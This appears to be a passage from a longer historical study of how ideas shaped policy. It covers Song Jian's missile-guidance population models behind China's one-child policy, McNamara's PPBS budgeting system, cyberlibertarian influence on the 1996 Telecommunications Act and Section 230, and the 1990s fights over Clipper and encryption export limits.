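Song Jian was a control engineer in China's missile programme who had studied in Moscow. He worked under Qian Xuesen, the programme's most famous scientist, who had written the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics*. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song came across European research that treated population as something to control. Back in China, he applied the mathematics of missile guidance to the country's birth rate.

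Control theory separates the state of a system, meaning the numbers that describe it now, from the control, which is whatever an operator can change. For a missile, the state includes position and speed, and the control is the angle of its fins. Song took the number of people at each age as the state and the average number of children per woman as the control. The goal was a target population. In simplified form, each year's calculation was:

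- people aged *a* + 1 next year = people aged *a* this year × the share who survive
- births = children per woman × the women of childbearing age, weighted by how likely they are to give birth at each age

For example, suppose a population of 90 million has 40 million people under 25, 30 million aged 25 to 49, and 20 million aged 50 to 74. Every 25 years, the oldest group dies and the other two each move up one. The 20 million women in the youngest group have all their children as they move up.

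| Children per woman | Now | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 90 million | 130 million | 190 million | 285 million |
| 2 | 90 million | 110 million | 120 million | 120 million |
| 1 | 90 million | 90 million | 70 million | 35 million |

At two children per woman, each couple only replaces itself, but the population still grows by a third because the large young generation has yet to grow old. A planner who wanted fewer than 90 million people in 50 years would have to choose one child per woman. But by then 40 million of the remaining 70 million people would be over 50, and a target for the total population doesn't account for who will look after them.

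Song's group used single years of age and real death rates. They published these projections in early 1980:

| Children per woman | China in 2000 | China in 2080 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 1.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | 1.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.1 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 1.05 billion | 0.4 billion |

They also estimated that China's food, water and economy could best support 650 to 700 million people a century later. The country already had nearly a billion, so only a fertility rate well below two births per woman would bring the population down to that level in time.

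The arithmetic was sound, but the figure of 4.3 billion depended on a 1975 birth rate that was already out of date. The estimate of the ideal population was weaker still, because it required guesses about farming and technology a century ahead. The state also could not control the birth rate as directly as a guidance computer moves a missile's fin, because a farming family that needs a son to support it in old age may hide a pregnancy or bribe an official.

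### The road to the one-child policy

China's government had been restricting births since the early 1970s, when it began telling couples to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. In 1978 its slogan was "one is best, two at most". By mid-1979 Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, was calling for a limit of one child.

Song's group presented its work at a population conference in Chengdu in December 1979. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a party school in Shanxi province, argued there that a one-child rule would age the population and be cruel to peasants. He proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births widely. Song's work then appeared in the national press and reached the vice-premier responsible for birth planning, Chen Muhua. Party officials discussed the question at meetings in the spring of 1980. On 25 September the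 Central Committee published an open letter asking party and Youth League members to have only one child. It warned that at 2.2 children per couple the population would pass 1.5 billion in forty years, and said that ageing would not be a problem for at least that long.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that the models were decisive. Mao Zedong's campaigns had wrecked the social sciences, and China's few population specialists worked with simple calculators, while Song had a missile ministry's computer and the prestige of the weapons programme. She says he presented a development problem as an emergency with a single numerical solution, which made Liang's two-child plan look unscientific. She thinks that without him leaders might well have settled on a gentler rule, especially for the countryside.

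Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai disagree in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). They argue that the leaders were already committed to strict limits before Song's projections reached them, and that officials had been using compulsion throughout the 1970s. Fertility had also fallen steeply, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three at the end of the decade. On this account, Song gave the leaders a scientific reason for a decision they had already made.

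The dates support Whyte and his colleagues on the direction of policy. Chen Yun wanted a one-child limit months before the Chengdu conference, and that December Chen Muhua said the government was dropping "two at most" from its slogan. Greenhalgh's case is stronger on what happened to the alternatives. Between December and the following September, the party still had to choose how strict to be with peasants, who were about four-fifths of the population, and Song's projections were the best argument against anyone who asked for leniency. He probably made the rule more uniform and harder to oppose, but China was unlikely to have kept a general two-child limit even without him.

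Even in Greenhalgh's version, this was what Hall calls a first-order change. The goal of slower population growth and the instrument, official birth limits, already existed, and the new policy changed the setting from two children to one. The consequences were still enormous. In 1983 officials carried out more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Rural resistance led the government to relax the rule from 1984, and most provinces eventually allowed farming couples a second child if the first was a girl. Liang got permission to try his two-child plan from 1985 in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi. Its population grew more slowly than China's as a whole between the 1982 and 2000 censuses. One county cannot represent the whole country, but the result suggests that the harsher rule achieved little that Liang's would not have. China ended the one-child limit at the start of 2016.

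### McNamara's budget

The American system grew out of economics and wartime operations research more than cybernetics, but it was also meant to run a large organisation by comparing results with goals. Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become secretary of defence in 1961, and he hired Charles Hitch, an economist from the RAND think tank. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), Hitch and Roland McKean had argued that the military should choose weapons by comparing each option's cost with what it achieved.

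Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force had each received a share of the money and planned largely for its own war. The Army stocked up for a long conflict while the Air Force prepared for a short nuclear one. The budget listed wages, equipment and construction, so a secretary could not easily see what the country was spending on, say, nuclear deterrence. Hitch's planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) changed this in three steps:

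1. In planning, officials set out the threats and what the forces should be able to do about them.
2. In programming, they grouped forces by purpose, whichever service owned them, and compared the options over several years. Navy submarines now competed with Air Force bombers and missiles.
3. In budgeting, they turned the first year of the resulting five-year plan into a request to Congress.

Suppose a missile costs $10 million over its lifetime and has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, while a bomber costs $60 million and destroys two targets on average. The missile costs $20 million per target destroyed and the bomber $30 million, so the bomber is worth buying only if it has some other advantage. Analysts also asked when to stop buying. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's analysis office, and K. Wayne Smith calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads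 would destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77 per cent.

McNamara used such comparisons to oppose a new bomber, the B-70, and to cancel Skybolt, an air-launched missile. He also held the number of Minuteman missiles to 1,000 when Air Force generals wanted far more. That exact figure was, by several accounts, the lowest he thought Congress would accept, and it did not come from analysis.

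PPBS is a clear case of an idea changing policy. Hitch published the method a year before McNamara adopted it, then took the job of installing it. Some of the change would have happened anyway. In 1949 the Hoover Commission had recommended organising budgets by purpose, and a 1958 law had strengthened the secretary's authority over the services. Another forceful secretary would probably have centralised decisions too, but might not have had a five-year plan or a staff of economists to challenge the generals' figures.

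### From the Pentagon to everyone else

In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the main civilian departments to adopt the system. McNamara's reputation was at its height, and Johnson was starting large programmes in health, education and poverty relief and wanted to show that they were worth the money. Some of the early studies were useful. Analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare estimated that persuading people to wear seat belts would prevent a death for less than $100, while screening for cervical cancer would cost about $3,500 per death prevented.

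Most departments could not do this kind of work. They had few trained analysts, and many of their programmes had more than one purpose. School lunches fed children and also used up farmers' surplus crops, so an analyst who judged them only by nutrition would miss one reason Congress paid for them. The departments sent the Bureau of the Budget thick reports that its examiners seldom used. In June 1971 the bureau's successor told the departments they no longer had to submit the reports, which ended the system outside the Pentagon without a formal announcement.

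Two political scientists explained the failure differently. Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1969 that the task was impossible, because nobody knew how to compare everything a government does in one framework. Allen Schick, writing in 1973, put more weight on how officials had introduced the system. Budget staff kept their old routines and the new analysts worked apart from them, so the analysis rarely reached the people who decided on the money. Congress also kept voting funds under its traditional headings, which its committees' power depended on. Schick's explanation fits the Pentagon better, because the system survived there even though Wildavsky's objection applies there too. The department renamed the system in 2003 and was still using it in 2024, when a commission created by Congress recommended replacing it because it was too slow.

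### Patrons and opponents

Technical quality does not explain how far these schemes got. Song's model was much simpler than OGAS, and his long-range target was the least defensible number any of the planners produced. But he offered China's leaders support for a measure they already favoured. The peasants who would suffer most from it had no say, and birth-planning officials stood to gain staff and authority.

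Glushkov's plan offered the Soviet leadership more control over the economy by taking power from the officials who ran it. The statistical office, Gosplan and the finance ministry all had a chance to delay or weaken the plan before the Politburo voted. Hitch's system threatened the American armed services in much the same way, and they had powerful allies in Congress. The difference was that McNamara, as secretary of defence, had legal authority over the services and wanted the analysis for his own use. Johnson's order required the same paperwork from civilian departments, whose heads did not want the analysis as McNamara did.

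Glushkov understood this problem. He recalled that the heads of the Soviet rocket and nuclear programmes could each take their difficulties straight to a Politburo member, but that he could not.

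## Did cyberlibertarians write the internet laws of 1996?

Cyberlibertarians wrote very little of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the largest revision of American communications law in sixty years. They hated the part that got the most attention at the time, a ban on indecent material online. They have a better claim to Section 230, a short passage in the Act that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Two members of Congress wrote it in response to a court ruling, and in its preamble they praised a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The movement may have influenced that wording, but Congress would probably have given online services some protection anyway. Judges later made the protection stronger than the law required.

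### Two manifestos

*Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* came out in August 1994. Alvin Toffler wrote it with Esther Dyson, who published a computer industry newsletter, the writer George Gilder, and George Keyworth, who had been President Reagan's science adviser. It used Toffler's idea that history comes in waves (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). In his scheme, wealth came from land and farm labour in the First Wave, from machines and mass production in the Second, and comes from knowledge in the Third. People can copy knowledge at almost no cost and adapt it to each customer, so large standardised organisations lose their advantage. The four expected government to shrink as well, "perhaps by 50 percent or more".

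They still wanted the government to do a lot first. It should define property rights in radio spectrum and software, and let companies write off equipment faster for tax, since chipmakers had to spread the cost of products with three-year lives over five years. They also wanted antitrust law to replace the regulation of telephone and cable prices, and phone and cable companies to be free to combine their networks. Cable already reached 57 million homes and the phone companies had far more fibre, so together they could build an interactive network sooner than if regulators made them compete.

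John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist, co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group for internet users. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." His reasons were that internet users had never consented to be governed and that governments had no means of enforcement that users needed to fear. He said online communities would deal with wrongs themselves, guided by the Golden Rule.

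Dyson and her co-authors disagreed with Barlow about property. They called defining it perhaps the most urgent task of government information policy, while he wrote that legal concepts of property did not apply online at all. Barlow's argument also has a gap. David Golumbia, a critic of digital culture, pointed out that cyberlibertarians tend to say both that governments cannot regulate the internet and that they must not, though the second claim is unnecessary if the first is true. Barlow could have answered that a government may fail to control the whole network and still do harm by jailing a few people. But he accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies, and they can regulate websites by acting against the people who run them, including their offices and bank accounts.

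Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, named cyberlibertarianism in 1997. He described it as enthusiasm for electronic life joined to right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and the economy. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010) reproduces his main objection, that the "Magna Carta" claims freedoms suited to individuals on behalf of enormous companies. The document says that the people own cyberspace, explains that this means private ownership, and then argues for letting large phone and cable companies work together. Winner asked what had become of the predicted collapse of large, centralised structures when Disney was buying ABC and Time Warner was buying Turner Broadcasting.

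This criticism fits the "Magna Carta" well but Barlow less well, because he attacked the "increasingly obsolete information industries" for trying to own ideas. Winner also cited the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment as proof of the creed's influence, but complaints of bias and a shortage of users in Congress explain the closure better.

### Civil libertarians and market conservatives

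The people whom Winner called cyberlibertarians belonged to two political camps. One consisted of civil-liberties groups, including EFF, the older American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Jerry Berman founded after leaving EFF in a dispute over a wiretapping law. These groups cared most about free speech and privacy, and they did not object to all regulation. EFF wanted Congress to require an "open platform", a network that anyone could publish on and that the companies owning the wires could not reserve for their own programmes. It also joined a coalition of about forty public-interest groups that wanted part of the network's capacity set aside for public use.

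The other camp was the Progress and Freedom Foundation, which published the "Magna Carta" and was close to Newt Gingrich. Phone and cable companies helped sponsor its conference. In the summer of 1995, the foundation presented a 110-page plan for communications policy at a meeting in Aspen, Colorado. In a *Wired* account of the plan, preserved by Elon University, Gingrich says, "I helped inspire it". He wanted to free the market for ten or fifteen years and only then consider whether it needed regulation.

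The camps mixed socially, and Barlow was at the Aspen meeting. Both camps opposed federal censorship of the internet and government control of encryption, but they held nearly opposite views on who should control the wires.

### What the Telecommunications Act took from them

Congress was working on a new communications law before either manifesto appeared. The 1984 break-up of AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, had created regional companies that were barred from selling long-distance calls. These companies wanted to sell long-distance service, long-distance companies wanted to sell local service, and cable companies wanted to sell telephone service. In June 1994, two months before the "Magna Carta", the Democratic-controlled House passed two bills to open these markets, each with more than 420 votes. The bills died in the Senate, and the Republicans who won control of Congress that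 November started again.

The foundation's 1995 plan makes it possible to check how much of the market conservatives' programme Congress adopted.

| What the foundation wanted | What the 1996 Act did |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with a tiny office in the executive branch | Kept the FCC and gave it dozens of new rules to write |
| End the regulation of cable prices | Ended it in 1999 for most packages above the basic one |
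| Let phone companies buy cable companies in their home regions | Let phone companies offer television, but mostly barred them from buying the local cable company |
| Privatise the radio spectrum | Kept the system of public licences |
| End the limits on foreign ownership | Kept the main limits |
| Replace universal service with small subsidies for the poor | Extended universal service to schools, libraries and rural health care |

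Only the cable price rule came close to what the foundation had asked for, and cable companies had lobbied hard for it. The Act also relaxed limits on how many radio and television stations one company could own, as broadcasters wanted. The Act required television sets to include the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes (Reams and Manz, *Federal Telecommunications Law*, 1997). A strict cyberlibertarian would have opposed such a federal rule on television design.

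The public-interest coalition did slightly better on universal service. Its allies had put help for schools and libraries into the 1994 bills, along with a provision reserving up to 5 per cent of network capacity for public use. That provision disappeared after the Republican victory, but the help for schools survived with the support of rural senators.

The media historian Fred Turner claims a less direct influence for the movement. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), he follows a network of writers and entrepreneurs from the communes of the 1960s to *Wired* and argues that they made deregulation look rebellious and modern. The network did have a connection to Gingrich, whom Dyson interviewed for *Wired* in August 1995. This helps explain why people who disliked Republicans might have welcomed a Republican telecommunications policy. But the companies that stood to gain from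 the Act had pressed for it for years, and the 1994 votes show that Congress was willing to open the markets before Gingrich became Speaker.

### A brokerage sues Prodigy

Section 230 began with an argument about libel. A newspaper that prints a false and damaging claim can be liable for it, because it chooses what to print. A bookshop is usually liable only if it knew or should have known what was in the book. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated the early online service CompuServe like a bookshop, because it did not review what appeared on its forums.

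Prodigy, a competitor that wanted to attract families, used software to screen for obscene words, and its guidelines asked users not to post insults or harass one another. In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its finance board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm, whose founder Jordan Belfort later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, sued Prodigy. On 24 May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had claimed control over what people posted.

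The two rulings together gave companies a reason to do nothing about offensive posts. A service that deleted some risked liability for the rest, while one that deleted none was fairly safe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this the "moderator's dilemma". One trial court could not settle the law for the whole country, but any company that ran a forum now had to take the risk seriously.

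### Senator Exon's blue book

Congress was worried instead about children seeing indecent material online. In February 1995 James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, introduced the Communications Decency Act, which would make it a crime to post such material where anyone under 18 could see it. He showed other senators a blue binder of pornography printed from the internet. On 14 June the Senate added his proposal to the telecommunications bill by 84 votes to 16. Few senators wanted to explain to voters why they had opposed it, and few knew the internet well. Cox (2020) cites a study which found that 52 per cent of the senators who voted for the proposal had no internet connection.

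Christopher Cox was a Republican congressman from California who built his own computers. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had agreed over lunch to look for a subject on which their parties had not yet taken sides. On 30 June they introduced the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. The bill would overturn the Prodigy ruling and encourage parents to use filtering software, so that families rather than the government would decide what children saw. It would also deny the FCC authority over the content or economics of the internet.

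Gingrich called Exon's proposal "clearly a violation of free speech". On 4 August the House voted 420 to 4 to add the Cox-Wyden bill to its version of the telecommunications bill, and nobody spoke against it. On the same day the House approved a package of amendments containing new criminal penalties for indecent messages to minors, so Cox's description of the vote as a rebuke to Exon is a little too simple.

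Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Some House members wanted to ban only material "harmful to minors", a narrower category than "indecent", but lost by one vote. Senators would not give up Exon's ban after 84 of them had voted for it, so the negotiators kept both the ban and Cox and Wyden's proposal. However, they removed the proposal's limit on the FCC, which was the clause closest to Barlow's idea of an internet without government. Congress passed the final bill on 1 February 1996, by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, and President Clinton signed it a week later.

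Barlow wrote his Declaration in Davos, Switzerland, on the day of the signing. In the email he sent with it, he called the Act an "atrocity" and complained that it would punish people for swearing online or discussing abortion openly. He did not mention Section 230, though it was in the same Act and would do far more than his Declaration to keep American courts away from online communities. Section 230 also depends on the authority he rejected, since it protects a website only because Congress can tell state courts which lawsuits to dismiss.

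### The Supreme Court and the indecency ban

The ACLU sued on the day Clinton signed the Act, with EFF among the plaintiffs. A second lawsuit came from nearly forty organisations, including the American Library Association, America Online (AOL) and Microsoft. EFF also asked websites to display a blue ribbon in support of free speech, and thousands did. Three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked the ban in June 1996, and the government appealed.

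The Supreme Court decided *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Congress has more freedom to regulate broadcasting than print, partly because there are only so many frequencies. The internet has no such shortage, so online speech deserves full protection.
2. A website usually could not tell how old its visitors were. To be sure of keeping indecent material from children, it would have to keep it from adults too, and adults have a right to see it.
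3. The word "indecent" was vague, and breaking the law could mean two years in prison. A parent who emailed birth-control advice to a 17-year-old at college might have committed a crime.
4. Filtering software could protect children with less harm to adult speech.

All nine justices agreed that the ban was unconstitutional as it applied to speech among adults. Two of them would have kept it for messages the sender knew were going only to minors. The existing laws against obscenity and child pornography stayed in force, and so did Section 230.

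This was a victory for the civil-liberties camp, though the Court implicitly rejected Barlow's theory by assuming that Congress could make laws for the internet within the limits of the Constitution. The movement's contribution is hard to separate from that of the ACLU, which had fought censorship since 1920 and would surely have sued without the cyberlibertarians. In 1989 the Court had already struck down a similar ban on indecent telephone messages. The plaintiffs helped the judges understand how the internet worked, but the ban would probably have fallen anyway.

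### One post and two protections

Section 230 protects a website both when it leaves a user's post up and when it takes one down. Suppose Ana writes on Townboard, a local website, that a restaurant served her rotten fish and that its owner bribes the health inspector. The bribery claim is false, and the owner wants to sue.

Ana wrote the post, so the owner can sue her. If he also sues Townboard, the first protection applies, under which a website may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else provided. A judge should dismiss the claim against Townboard even if it deletes other rude posts every day, which is the opposite of the Prodigy ruling.

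Now suppose Townboard deletes the review and Ana sues to have it put back. The second protection covers a website that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects it. According to ProPublica, the two protections together meant that companies could remove posts that might drive away users or advertisers, and did not have to investigate every nasty remark they left up.

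Townboard would lose its protection if it helped create the false claim. If Ana had written only that the fish was bad, and an editor had added the line about bribes, the owner could sue Townboard over that line. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this principle to Roommates.com, which required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Because the site had required the answers, it could not say they came only from users.

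Congress wrote exceptions into Section 230 from the start. The law does not protect websites from federal criminal charges or from claims under intellectual property or communications privacy law. States can enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it preempts state laws that would make a website liable where it grants immunity.

### Who wrote Section 230?

Cox says that he drafted the bill after reading news reports of the Prodigy case, and that "No company or lobbyist contacted me." The bill's timing and text support his account of the cause. He and Wyden introduced it five weeks after the ruling, and it deals with the exact problem the judge had created. But Cox was writing twenty-five years later, in defence of his own law, and had by then joined the board of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies.

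Online services lobbied Congress in 1995 over Exon's bill, which ended up with several defences for companies that only provided access. Berman's Center for Democracy and Technology ran a working group of companies and civil-liberties organisations that recommended parental controls instead of a ban, and the Center supported the Cox-Wyden bill. This suggests that the idea of "family empowerment" was already circulating among people who wanted to stop Exon's bill, though it does not prove that Cox's memory of the first draft is wrong.

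Gingrich and his allies helped more with passing the amendment than with writing it. Cox was in the House leadership, and he had the support of the Speaker, the majority leader and the chairman of the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. Under a different Speaker, the House might never have voted on the amendment. Gingrich's support counts as influence by the market conservatives, though he also had an ordinary political reason to embarrass a Senate Democrat.

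The preamble to Section 230 has the clearest traces of cyberlibertarianism. It says that the internet has flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", much as the "Magna Carta" had credited the growth of computer networks to the government's absence. No known draft or memorandum shows Cox copying the earlier text, and as a Californian conservative he could have written that sentence without drawing on it.

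Golumbia saw the law as part of a larger pattern in which cyberlibertarian ideas had spread so widely, even on the left, that democracies were losing the power to regulate technology. The preamble partly supports him, and ideas can influence politicians who never join a movement. But the people who voted for Cox-Wyden had many reasons. Nancy Pelosi thought that Exon's ban would discourage serious discussion of HIV, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who wanted life sentences for makers of child pornography, thought it would not work. If everyone who prefers Section 230 to Exon's ban is a cyberlibertarian, the claim that cyberlibertarianism was influential becomes true by definition. A hostile review in the journal *Logos*, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, similarly complains that Golumbia sets cyberlibertarianism against "democracy" without defining democracy.

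European law suggests that the United States would very likely have given websites some protection from liability for users' posts even without the cyberlibertarian movement. European governments had no Barlow or Gingrich, but the European Union adopted a similar, weaker rule in 2000, since no large forum could check every message in advance. Under that rule, a site loses its protection if it knows that a post is illegal and does not act quickly.

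The American rule is distinctive because a website can keep its protection after somebody complains, and Congress did not clearly decide that. In April 1995 a prankster used AOL to advertise T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received furious calls and death threats, and he sued AOL for being slow to remove the messages. His lawyers argued that AOL was like a bookshop that had been warned about a book. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that if every complaint created a risk of liability, companies would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed that ruling. The strongest part of Section 230 therefore owes at least as much to AOL's lawyers and the judges in that case as to any manifesto.

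### Exceptions since 2018

Congress cut back Section 230 for the first time in 2018, because of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. Young women who had been trafficked through the site sued it, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage. Cox thinks the courts should have ruled the other way under the existing law, since Backpage had edited advertisements to hide what they were selling. The plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen not to argue that the site helped create the advertisements. In a later case the lawyers did argue this, and a judge let one woman's claim go ahead.

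Congress had by then changed the law with a 2018 statute known as FOSTA. It let victims and state prosecutors pursue websites in many sex-trafficking cases and made it a federal crime to run a site to promote prostitution. Federal agents had used older laws to shut down Backpage a few days before the president signed FOSTA. Congress's auditors reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought the new charge only once.

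The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress left the wording of Section 230 alone and put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcement. For this one kind of content, the United States now has a rule like the one Zeran wanted, under which a platform must act once it receives a complaint.

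### Is a recommendation the company's own speech?

The hardest question for the courts is how to treat a website whose software chooses which posts to show people. Ana wrote the review, but if Townboard goes beyond storing it and sends it to 10,000 people because its software predicts that they will click, that is Townboard's own act. Its lawyers would reply that publishers choose what to show, so a lawsuit over that choice still treats Townboard as a publisher.

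In *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. The family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack in Paris had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, and the Court found that they had little chance of winning with or without Section 230. Appeals courts have since disagreed on the question. In 2024 the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania let a mother sue TikTok after it recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In February 2025 the federal appeals court covering South Carolina rejected a suit against Facebook brought on behalf of the daughter of a pastor murdered in Charleston. She claimed that Facebook's software had helped radicalise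 the killer, but the judges held that arranging other people's posts was publishing, which Section 230 protects.

Other plaintiffs avoid the issue by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. Their claim concerned a feature Snap had built and did not depend on what users posted.

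### The campaign for repeal

Both parties have wanted to repeal Section 230, usually for opposite reasons. Cox (2022) recounts in *Section 230* that Joe Biden called for repeal during the 2020 campaign because Facebook would not take down false advertisements about him, while the Trump administration complained that platforms took down too much. Biden later spoke of reform instead. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

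More recent bills would set an expiry date for Section 230 to force companies to negotiate a replacement. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the responsible House committee published a draft of such a bill in 2024. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would end Section 230 two years after the bill passes. Its supporters say parents whose children were harmed online should be able to put their case to a jury, as they could with any other product.

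Cox argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that repeal would kill the internet, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation that interviewed him. He expects that websites would again have to choose, as they did after the Prodigy ruling, between removing nearly everything risky and moderating nothing. That probably overstates the danger, since the Constitution would still protect many decisions about what to publish. But a website would have to prove in case after case that its decisions were protected, which a large company can afford more easily than the owner of a small forum.

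Section 230 was still law when it turned thirty in February 2026. Perrino (2026) defended it as necessary for a safer internet in *30 Years of Section 230*, written for the Internet Society, a non-profit. Its opponents have agreed more easily on ending it than on what should replace it. A Democrat who wants platforms to remove more falsehoods and a Republican who wants them to remove fewer conservative posts can both vote for an expiry date, even though they want different laws to follow.

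## Which other internet rules did cyberlibertarians win or lose?

Cyberlibertarians got most of what they wanted on encryption and internet taxes, only part of it on domain names, and lost badly on copyright. Business interests explain much of this. Software exporters and online services sided with the movement on encryption and taxes, while film studios and record companies opposed it on copyright. Governments have since regained much of their control over what people see online, though strong encryption is still legal and far more common than it was in the 1990s.

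### The Clipper chip

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that gives each person two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use Ana's public key to scramble a message to her, but only her private key can unscramble it, so strangers can write to each other in secret. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that did this for email.

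The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that they would no longer be able to listen in. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip for telephones, known as Clipper. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the programme voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the devices that other buyers would follow. Clipper relied on key escrow, which meant that the government kept a copy of every chip's key. A wiretap would have worked like this:

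1. The government splits the copy of a chip's key in two. The Commerce Department's standards agency keeps one half and the Treasury keeps the other, so neither can decode a call alone.
2. When two people talk, their chips scramble the call with a temporary key. They also send a short block of data containing a serial number and the temporary key, which is itself locked with the chip's own key.
3. Police with legal authority record the call, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their halves.
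4. They join the halves, unlock the temporary key and decode the call.

The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wanted everyone to have strong encryption, led much of the early opposition. Hughes (1993), one of their founders, defined privacy in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He expected cryptography to spread across the globe regardless of the law, according to a copy of the essay at Elon University. The cypherpunks planned a boycott of AT&T, which had agreed to use the chip, and civil-liberties groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a petition.

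*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by supporters of encryption at the think tank New America, reports that only two of 320 public comments on the Clipper chip plan were favourable. Apple, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that objected. They disliked having to buy from a single supplier and doubted that foreigners would want a telephone that American police could tap.

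In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the Clipper wiretap. The receiving chip checked the block of data using a code with only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. The scrambled call would then go through with a block that was useless to the police. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow" to Clipper, but the administration still spent another three years promoting versions of key escrow that used software and let private companies hold the keys.

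### Encryption as a weapon

The government had more power over exports than over domestic sales. Until 1996 it classed encryption software as a munition, and it usually refused to license exports with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tried a million keys a second would find a 40-bit key within thirteen days, but it might need almost 2,300 years to find a 56-bit key. American companies could sell stronger products at home, but many sold the weak version everywhere to avoid making two versions.

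In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let the companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop systems that kept a spare key for the police. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on such systems, and more than fifty eventually joined. The cypherpunks would not accept a spare key on any terms, but the exporters mainly wanted products they could sell abroad, and some of them would have tolerated police access if their foreign customers had. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and had lobbied hard against Clipper, later said of government access, "I've always felt that the capability should be there," in an interview with Jarvis and Martin for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why key escrow failed.

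Other governments did not want the system either. In 1997 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. The Clinton administration then gave way in stages:

- In September 1998 it dropped the demand for spare keys and eased exports of 56-bit products, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). Two months earlier, EFF had embarrassed officials by building a machine for less than $250,000 that cracked a 56-bit key in 56 hours.
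- In September 1999 it agreed to allow exports of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) excluded only seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism.
- In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into force. It also let people publish open-source encryption code without a review, if they sent the government a copy or the web address.
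- In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

The old limits still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many phones and websites into using 1990s export keys, which by then took only hours to crack.

### Daniel Bernstein's source code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he would need a licence to export the code, his academic paper or his instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. Posting the code on the internet counted as exporting it, but printing it in a book did not. The department let one engineer send a cryptography textbook abroad but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

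Bernstein sued in 1995 with EFF's support. His lawyers argued that the Constitution protects source code as speech because programmers write it for other people to read, as mathematicians write equations. Requiring a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. Officials could also refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, and no court could review their decision. The government replied that it was controlling what the software did and was not trying to suppress Bernstein's ideas.

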